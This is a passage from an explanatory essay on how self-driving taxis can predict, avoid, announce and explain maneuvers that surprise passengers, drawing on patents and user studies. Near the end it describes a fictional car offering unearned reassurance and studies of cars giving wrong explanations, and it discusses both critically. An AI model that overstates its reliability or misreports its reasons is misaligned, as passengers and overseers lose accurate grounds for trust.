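Predicting what will alarm a passenger can require sensitive information. Ngo and colleagues recorded volunteers, who had signed consent forms, with three cameras, a microphone and a watch that measured heart rate. A similar system in a robotaxi could capture private conversations and signs of illness, including those of a second passenger who never agreed to be recorded. Even without the recordings, a profile that marks someone as unusually anxious could interest an insurer or an employer.

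One way to protect passengers' privacy is to process the data inside the car. Software could reduce the video to a simple estimate, such as "probably not watching the road", and delete the images immediately. The company could also make monitoring optional and let passengers see or erase their profiles. These measures limit what can leak, but passengers would have to trust the company to follow them, and some may still feel uneasy with a camera pointed at them, which could add to the discomfort the system is meant to reduce.

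The results for faces and skin conductance are weak, so a company has little reason to collect most of this data. Gaze data is harder to replace, because the car's other sensors can't detect whether the passenger has seen a cyclist ahead. If a passenger declines the camera, the car can assume they haven't seen the cyclist.

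## Choosing, announcing and explaining the maneuver

A car that can predict when a maneuver will surprise its passenger can choose one the passenger is more likely to expect. If a surprising maneuver is still the best one, the car can warn the passenger first or explain the maneuver afterwards.

### Surprise as a cost, safety as a limit

Planning software commonly generates several candidate trajectories, gives each a cost for things like delay and hard braking, and picks the cheapest. To avoid startling the passenger as well, the planner needs one more term:

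minimize J(y) + λ × S(y), subject to risk(y) ≤ r

J(y) is the ordinary cost of trajectory y, and S(y) is the surprise it would cause, in bits. The weight λ sets how much ordinary cost the planner will accept to avoid one bit of surprise. Before comparing costs, the planner discards every trajectory whose risk exceeds the limit r.

Take the passenger from the earlier example, who is reading, hasn't seen the cyclist ahead and thinks there is only a 2% chance that the car will swerve. Suppose the car must leave the cyclist at least 1.5 meters of room. The ordinary costs in the table are invented.

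| Maneuver | Gap to the cyclist | Ordinary cost | Surprise (bits) | Total cost if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.6 meters | 0 | 0.2 | Discarded |
| Slow and follow | Stays behind | 5 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Swerve and pass | 1.8 meters | 2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

The car swerves when the weight on surprise is 1, but slows down and follows when the weight is above 1.5, because avoiding two bits of surprise then outweighs three points of ordinary cost. If the passenger has seen the cyclist, slowing down causes 1.7 bits of surprise and swerving only 0.7, so the car swerves whatever the weight.

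The safety limit matters because a planner that only penalized danger could accept it to avoid surprising the passenger. Suppose passing too close added a penalty of 6 instead of being forbidden. Without a surprise term, the car would still swerve, with a total penalty of 2. With the surprise term weighted at λ = 1, continuing would have a total penalty of 6.2, lower than both alternatives, so the car would pass too close to the cyclist to avoid disturbing a passenger who is reading. A larger penalty for passing too close would fix this case, but a large enough λ could make the car choose the close pass again.

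A company could set λ from passengers' ratings, and raise it for someone whose past ratings suggest that they are easily alarmed.

### Waymo's patents

Waymo holds a patent on a method of this kind, *Assessing surprise for autonomous vehicles* (2022). The software first estimates what an observer can perceive. In a simple version, it assumes that another driver sees everything within 180 degrees in front of them, except what other vehicles hide. A prediction model then uses only that information to produce a first probability distribution over what the observer expects the car to do.

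The planner then proposes a trajectory. The software simulates the scene perhaps half a second into that trajectory and forecasts the observer's expectations again. The surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two forecast distributions.

Suppose a driver behind the car gives a 5% chance to a lane change. After the car has drifted sideways for half a second, the driver gives it 70%. The surprise is

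0.3 log₂(0.3/0.95) + 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.05) ≈ 2.2 bits

If a turn signal had already raised the driver's estimate to 60%, the same evidence would raise it to 98.5% and carry only about 0.6 bits.

The software repeats the comparison at several points along the trajectory and adds up the results, giving later ones less weight. The planner can penalize each trajectory by its total, or it can look for one with no surprise and, if there is none, raise the acceptable level step by step until a trajectory meets it. The car might also honk to warn others of a surprising maneuver. Engineers could compare versions of the software by how much surprise they cause per mile.

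Giving later surprises less weight makes sense when the forecast is uncertain, but it could lead the planner to delay a surprising lane change until it has to make an abrupt one. The measure is also a form of Bayesian surprise, so it can count changes of belief that wouldn't startle anyone.

The patent's claims include a prediction model trained from a passenger's perspective, but its worked examples concern drivers of nearby vehicles. For a passenger, the software would need to estimate where they are looking as well as what blocks their view. A follow-up patent, *Assessing surprise for autonomous vehicles* (2024), gives the example of a car that brakes in an intersection for an object that doesn't exist. Penalizing surprising maneuvers might not prevent this, because the safety limit will rule out driving through any object the software treats as real, however surprising the braking is.

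*Predictability-Based Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Assessments* (Refaat, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a Waymo patent application, describes a separate score for how predictable a planned trajectory is. The car's software for forecasting the paths of other road users also forecasts the car's own path. It can do this without knowing the planned route, as a bystander would. A neural network compares the planned trajectory with these forecasts and scores it, for example from 0 (very unpredictable) to 1 (very predictable). The planner can combine this score with others to rank candidate trajectories.

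The network learns from driving logs. Its training data labels the path a human driver took as predictable and a sufficiently different path as unpredictable. These labels are imperfect. If a driver went straight at an intersection where half of all drivers turn right, the data may label the right turn unpredictable, even though it would have been nearly as predictable as going straight.

Refaat and colleagues give the example of a car that has started to change lanes when its planner finds a slightly better path back in the original lane. Other drivers expect the car to finish the lane change, so it should do so unless it has a strong reason to turn back, such as avoiding a collision. The score suits this case well because it concerns what people usually do. It would suit the roadworks less well, since drivers hardly ever cross a solid center line into the oncoming lane, so the score might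 be low even when a worker is waving the car across.

A patent describes an invention. It doesn't show that Waymo's cars use either method, or that passengers would notice a difference if they did.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly. What an observer needs from a car's motion therefore depends on whether they know where it is going.

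Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give formulas for both. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. If C is the cost that the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as the length of its path, a trajectory ξ has the score

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

To infer a goal, the observer considers how well the motion so far fits each possibility. Let D_G be the extra cost of reaching goal G by way of the path seen so far, compared with the cheapest route from the start. The observer's belief in G is then

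P(G | path so far) = exp(−D_G) P(G) / Σ exp(−D_g) P(g)

where P(G) is the belief before the robot moves and the sum covers all possible goals g. Legibility is the average belief in the true goal G* over the whole motion, with a weight f(t) that counts early moments more:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The two properties can favor different paths when a delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead. The robotaxi intends to pass it, and its passenger knows this from the screen. The driver behind thinks the robotaxi is equally likely to pass the van or stop behind it. The most efficient path stays in the middle of the lane and steers out late. Drifting left early is slightly less efficient, but it would make little sense for a car that was about to stop. The table shows the situation after one second, using invented costs, with C measured relative to the lowest-cost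 path.

| | Steer out late | Drift left early |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost if the goal is to pass | 0 | 0.5 |
| Extra cost if the goal is to stop | 0 | 2.5 |
| Following driver's belief that the car will pass | 50% | 88% |
| Predictability for the passenger | 1 | 0.61 |

On the late path, the driver behind might be 50%, 50% and 90% sure of what the car intends to do after one, two and three seconds. On the early path, those figures might be 88%, 95% and 99%. Averaging them with weights of 3, 2 and 1 gives legibility scores of 0.57 for the late path and 0.92 for the early one. The early drift is much clearer to the driver behind but somewhat odd to the passenger.

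Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether observers experience this conflict. They showed 432 people videos of a simulated dot, a robot called HERB or a human hand moving toward one of two nearby objects. Some viewers rated how well the motion matched what they had imagined, and others stopped the video once they knew the goal. The predictable motion was rated 0.8 points higher on average on a seven-point scale. On a measure that rewards fast, correct guesses, the legible motion scored 6.75 and the predictable motion 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The effects were statistically significant but small.

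HERB was an exception, because its legible motion matched expectations at least as well as its predictable motion. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought its big hand might knock over the other object. The formulas depend on the cost function that the observer has in mind. A company would have to learn that function from passengers, who may also disagree about what a robotaxi will do.

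Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), people became less confident about the robot's goal once its motion was too strange. They may have stopped comparing goals and decided that the robot was broken. The planner therefore increases legibility only while C[ξ] ≤ β, where C[ξ] measures how unexpected the motion is and β is the highest value that still helps observers. A legible path within this limit can still pass closer to an obstacle than people expect, so a car would also need the separate limit on risk.

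Unlike a robot arm, a car can use a turn signal to communicate its goal without changing its path. If the signal makes the driver behind initially think a pass is 90% likely rather than 50%, the car can steer out late and still be about as clear as it would be with an early drift. Some people may miss a message conveyed by motion alone, especially a passenger absorbed in a book. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that distraction changes how people respond to a legible robot in a hallway.

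### Fitting the passenger's expectations or correcting them

The passenger may expect the wrong maneuver because they lack information that the car has. Researchers in automated planning describe this as a difference between the robot's own model of the task and the model the human believes the robot is using. In explicable planning, the robot picks a plan that makes sense in the human's model, even if that plan is somewhat worse in the robot's own model. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its plan and tells the human enough for them to expect it.

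Suppose the passenger at the roadworks looks up just before the car crosses the center line. The table shows how bad each option seems to the passenger, in invented points.

| Option | No message | "Lane closed ahead" | "Lane closed ahead. A worker is waving us across." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on in the lane | 10 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Stop and wait | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cross the center line | 60 | 60 | 25 |

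Without a message, the passenger expects the car to drive on. If they learn only the first fact, they expect it to stop, and they expect it to cross only when they know both. Logically, mentioning only the worker's wave would not be enough, because driving on would still look like the best option. In practice, most people would guess from the wave that something is blocking the lane, so the car could give a shorter explanation than a planning program would calculate.

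Under explicable planning, the car would stop behind the hole, as many passengers would expect, but it would then block the lane for no good reason. Correcting the passenger's model is better here. When two routes are similar and the choice is harmless, it may be simpler to take the one the passenger expects and say nothing.

The car's model of a passenger should also include what the passenger can perceive. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning for robots that work with people, describes a form of legible planning that includes a sensor model for the human's imperfect observations. A robotaxi's version would have to allow for the passenger having seen neither the hole nor the worker.

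### Warning the passenger about a maneuver

An announcement changes the probabilities in the surprise cost. If "Moving left to pass a cyclist" raises the reading passenger's belief in a swerve from 2% to 80%, the surprisal of the swerve falls from 5.6 to 0.3 bits. With λ at 1, the announcement lowers the surprise cost by up to 5.3 points. For a passenger who already thought a swerve 60% likely, surprisal would fall by only 0.4 bits. If the penalty for each interruption is 1 point, the car should warn only the first passenger.

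Motional's patent application, *Graphical User Interface for Display of Autonomous Vehicle Behaviors* (2022), describes a system that decides in a similar way whether to announce a maneuver. When the car predicts that it will need a maneuver to avoid an object, it checks a stored profile of the passenger's comfort to determine whether the maneuver will make them less comfortable. If so, the screen shows the car, the object and a symbol or text for the maneuver. A speaker can also announce it, and the armrest or seat can vibrate.

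In one version, the car avoids confusing passengers by alerting them only when it is about to brake and displaying explanations only for nearby objects. The warning should still leave enough time to grab a door handle or hold on to a bag. Passengers could set how early the warning comes and ask the speaker for more information. If nobody is on board, the car skips the warning.

The application also describes waiting for more sensor data before showing an object, so that noise doesn't make a nonexistent pedestrian appear on the screen. The wait reduces false warnings but also delays real ones.

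Speech takes time as well. One of the application's sample messages, "Slowing down for pedestrian crossing the street", takes 2.8 seconds to say at 2.5 words per second, and a car going 50 kilometers per hour covers 39 meters in that time. A message like this suits a crosswalk the car can detect from far away. A vibration can signal sudden braking much sooner but can't convey the reason for it.

Like Waymo's patents, the application describes what engineers intended, not what passengers experience. The design also depends on the car being able to predict a drop in one person's comfort, which researchers have found difficult.

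### Before or after

Newman's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes a University of Michigan study on the timing of explanations, conducted with drivers in a simulated talking car. If an accident has halted traffic ahead, the car can change its route and explain later, announce the change first, or ask the passenger.

Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, summarized the result in DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. Explanations increased trust, but "only if they are given before the car takes actions". Explanations given afterwards seemed to have little effect.

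| | Message before the maneuver | Message after the maneuver |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at this maneuver | Can be much lower | Unchanged |
| Time to brace | Yes, if the message is early enough | None |
| Surprise at similar maneuvers later | May be lower | May be lower |
| Main risk | The car may change its plan | The passenger may already distrust the car |

The result concerns trust, not surprise or fear. Even if a message after hard braking does little for trust, it may still be worth giving, because a frightened passenger could learn from it that the car had avoided a child and had not malfunctioned.

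Announcing a maneuver also makes it more awkward to cancel. If the passenger is 95% confident that the car will do what it announced, canceling causes 4.3 bits of surprise, whereas driving on without having announced anything would have caused almost none. The car should therefore be fairly sure of its plan before announcing it, but waiting gives the passenger less notice.

### "The car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

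A short announcement can include the action, the reason or both. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) compared these options in a driving simulator with automatic braking. The car gave each message before it acted.

| Message | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How | "The car is braking" | Poor driving performance |
| Why | "Obstacle ahead" | Better driving performance, and drivers preferred it |
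| How and why | Both | Safest driving performance, but more negative feelings |

The participants were drivers, so they could act on the information. A robotaxi passenger can't, so the combined message loses most of its safety benefit but may still cause negative feelings. When the car brakes, explaining only the reason is probably better, because passengers can already feel the braking. Before the car changes lanes or crosses the center line, passengers may not know what it is about to do unless the message tells them.

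In *Exploring the Role of Predictability in Fostering Passenger Trust in Autonomous Ride-Hailing*, Yuan (2025) had 19 people try three passenger interfaces in a stationary simulator modeled on Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service. One showed a map from above, one showed the road from the passenger's viewpoint, and one added spoken messages such as "Turning left to avoid pedestrians" to the road view. Participants rated how mentally demanding each interface was.

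| Interface | Average mental demand |
|---|---|
| Map, no speech | 3.95 |
| Road view, no speech | 5.63 |
| Road view with spoken reasons | 3.53 |

Yuan concludes that both the road view and the speech reduced mental demand. The averages support only the claim about speech, since the road view alone was more demanding than the map. Adding speech to the road view lowered its score by 2.1 points, but only to 0.4 points below the silent map. The speech may mainly have made up for a display that was harder to follow. Yuan did not test the map with speech, so the study can't show whether spoken reasons would help passengers with an easier display.

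### Learning the car's habits in advance

A person who knows how a car tends to behave needs fewer announcements. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (Shen, Wijayaratne and Driggs-Campbell, 2021) presents AutoPreview, which familiarizes people with this behavior before the automation takes control. The person drives by hand while the system previews what it would do in the same situation and what might happen as a result.

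The researchers tested a prototype on ten people with three-minute videos from the CARLA simulator. Five people watched the automation drive a car, and five watched a drive with AutoPreview's messages. All ten then saw eight new five-second scenes, marked when they thought the automation would change lanes, and stated how confident they were.

| | AutoPreview | Direct observation |
|---|---|---|
| Average timing error, weighted by confidence | 0.67 | 1.09 |
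| Average confidence | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The AutoPreview group's weighted error was 39% lower, but the weighting makes this hard to interpret. If the researchers multiplied each error by the person's confidence without dividing by the total confidence, less confident people would get better scores for the same mistakes. Dividing each group's average weighted error by its average confidence roughly corrects for this and gives errors of 1.22 and 1.40, a difference of only 13%. If the researchers did divide by the total, the original figures stand. In either case, ten people are too few for a firm conclusion.

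The lower confidence isn't necessarily a fault, because people who had directly watched the car drive were more confident and apparently less accurate, a combination that leads to surprise.

A robotaxi passenger never drives, so AutoPreview would need another form, such as a short video before the first trip. It could show the car waiting a long time at a left turn or creeping past a parked van. The prototype indicated only the timing of the car's actions, and Shen and colleagues point out that it couldn't convey subtler behavior, such as how gently the car would brake. Gentle braking may matter more to an anxious passenger than knowing when the car will act.

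### When the explanation is wrong

A self-driving car can drive correctly and still give a wrong explanation of what it is doing. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such errors on 232 people who watched simulated drives online. Each participant saw nine scenes three times, with identical driving but different explanations.

In one scene, a car braked for a pedestrian. The accurate message was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason. The third also got the action wrong, announcing that the car was merging right. After each video, participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 and said whether they would rely on the car or take control themselves.

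| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

A wrong reason alone lowered confidence in the driving by about 1.5 points, although the driving hadn't changed. In the third version, confidence fell by another 0.45 points when the announced action would have caused a crash if the car had taken it.

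The effect on confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but it may be reasonable. A car that mentions a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misidentified the pedestrian. It braked correctly this time, but a car that confuses the two could predict the next person's movements badly. Neither the participants nor a real passenger could tell whether the mistake was in the message or in the perception software.

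The study probably made errors easy to notice, because people watched the road closely and also saw the same scene with an accurate explanation. It had no version without an explanation, so it doesn't show whether an accurate explanation is better than none, or how often explanations must be right to be worth giving. The participants were young, averaging 23.6 years old, and didn't feel the car move.

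### Maneuvers that have to surprise

In some emergencies, every safe option is surprising. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 meters ahead of a car going 50 kilometers per hour. If the car brakes at 8 meters per second squared, it needs about 12 meters to stop, so it must start braking within 0.57 seconds. The safety limit rules out every gentler option, so the penalty for surprising the passenger doesn't affect the choice. If the car warned its passenger in a full sentence before braking, it would hit the pedestrian before the sentence ended. The car should brake, tighten the seat belts if it can, and explain afterwards.

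In its 2022 patent, Waymo proposes that a car facing an imminent collision choose the least surprising trajectory, to avoid making the situation worse. This makes sense if several options are equally safe for the people directly involved, because other drivers can avoid a car more easily when they can anticipate its path. It would be dangerous as a general rule, since continuing straight ahead is often the least surprising option.

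### The passenger and everyone else

A maneuver that suits the passenger may surprise people outside the car. Suppose a traffic light turns yellow when the robotaxi could either stop firmly or continue legally and safely. A cautious passenger thinks there is an 80% chance that it will stop, while the driver close behind thinks there is an 80% chance that it will continue.

| | Passenger's surprisal | Following driver's surprisal | Sum |
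|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.3 bits | 2.3 bits | 2.6 bits |
| Continue | 2.3 bits | 0.3 bits | 2.6 bits |

Although the sums are equal, surprising the driver behind is more dangerous than surprising the passenger, because that driver may run into the back of the car. Surprise that makes a collision more likely should be counted in the risk estimate, where comfort can't outweigh it. In this case, the car should continue.

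*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) addresses motion planning for several observers at once. A robotaxi can handle part of this problem more easily, because everyone on the street can see it move but only the passenger can hear the cabin speaker. It can drive the way other road users expect and explain the maneuver to the passenger, perhaps by saying "Continuing through, a car is close behind". This won't help if the passenger still hates the maneuver after hearing the reason, or if there is no time to give one.

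### Too many messages

Passengers could easily ignore an important announcement if the car also announced every lane change and every touch of the brakes. On a 20-minute trip with 40 of these, they would hear a message every 30 seconds on average, usually about something they expected or wouldn't have noticed.

*Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel, 2024) describes a fictional robotaxi ride in heavy rain with a nervous mother and her teenage son. The son is learning to drive and wants a reason for every lane change. The spoken answers give the mother a headache, so she switches them to text on the screen. The car then brakes suddenly for a pedestrian, and her anxiety returns. The story illustrates, though it doesn't prove, that one setting may not suit everyone in the cabin. Text works well for the son, but the mother needs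 a voice or a vibration for the sudden braking.

The penalty for an interruption should therefore rise with the number of recent messages. If the penalty is 1 point for the first message and increases by 1 point for each further message within five minutes, a warning that saves 5.3 bits is still worth giving as the fifth message when λ = 1. A warning that saves 1.5 bits is worth giving only as the first.

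### Reassurance the car has not earned

In the same story, the car first tries to calm the mother by saying, "don't worry, I am trained to handle this situation and have never crashed." She asks for more, and is satisfied when the car displays the vehicles it has detected and where it predicts they will go. The car can drive safely in the rain, so her trust is justified, but the same display could have persuaded her just as well if the car had misread the scene.

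Displaying the planned path can make drivers trust the car too much. In the earlier experiment with projected displays, seeing the path raised drivers' trust even though the car had failed. The path shows only where the car plans to go, and a smooth line between two cones looks convincing even if the lane is closed.

Passengers may not catch such errors. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues cite a study in which people without expertise tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system. A passenger who has been reading can't easily check a message against the road, and a long record of correct messages gives them little reason to try. A company that judged its announcements by how calm passengers felt would favor confident wording, whether or not the software was reliable.

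The car can reduce this problem by reporting what it has detected instead of assuring passengers that it can handle the situation. Before crossing the center line, it could announce "Lane closed ahead. A worker is waving us across." A passenger who looks up can check both facts. If the car has stopped because it can't interpret the worker's gesture, it could announce "Waiting for a remote assistant to check the roadworks," which explains the stop without presenting a guess as fact.
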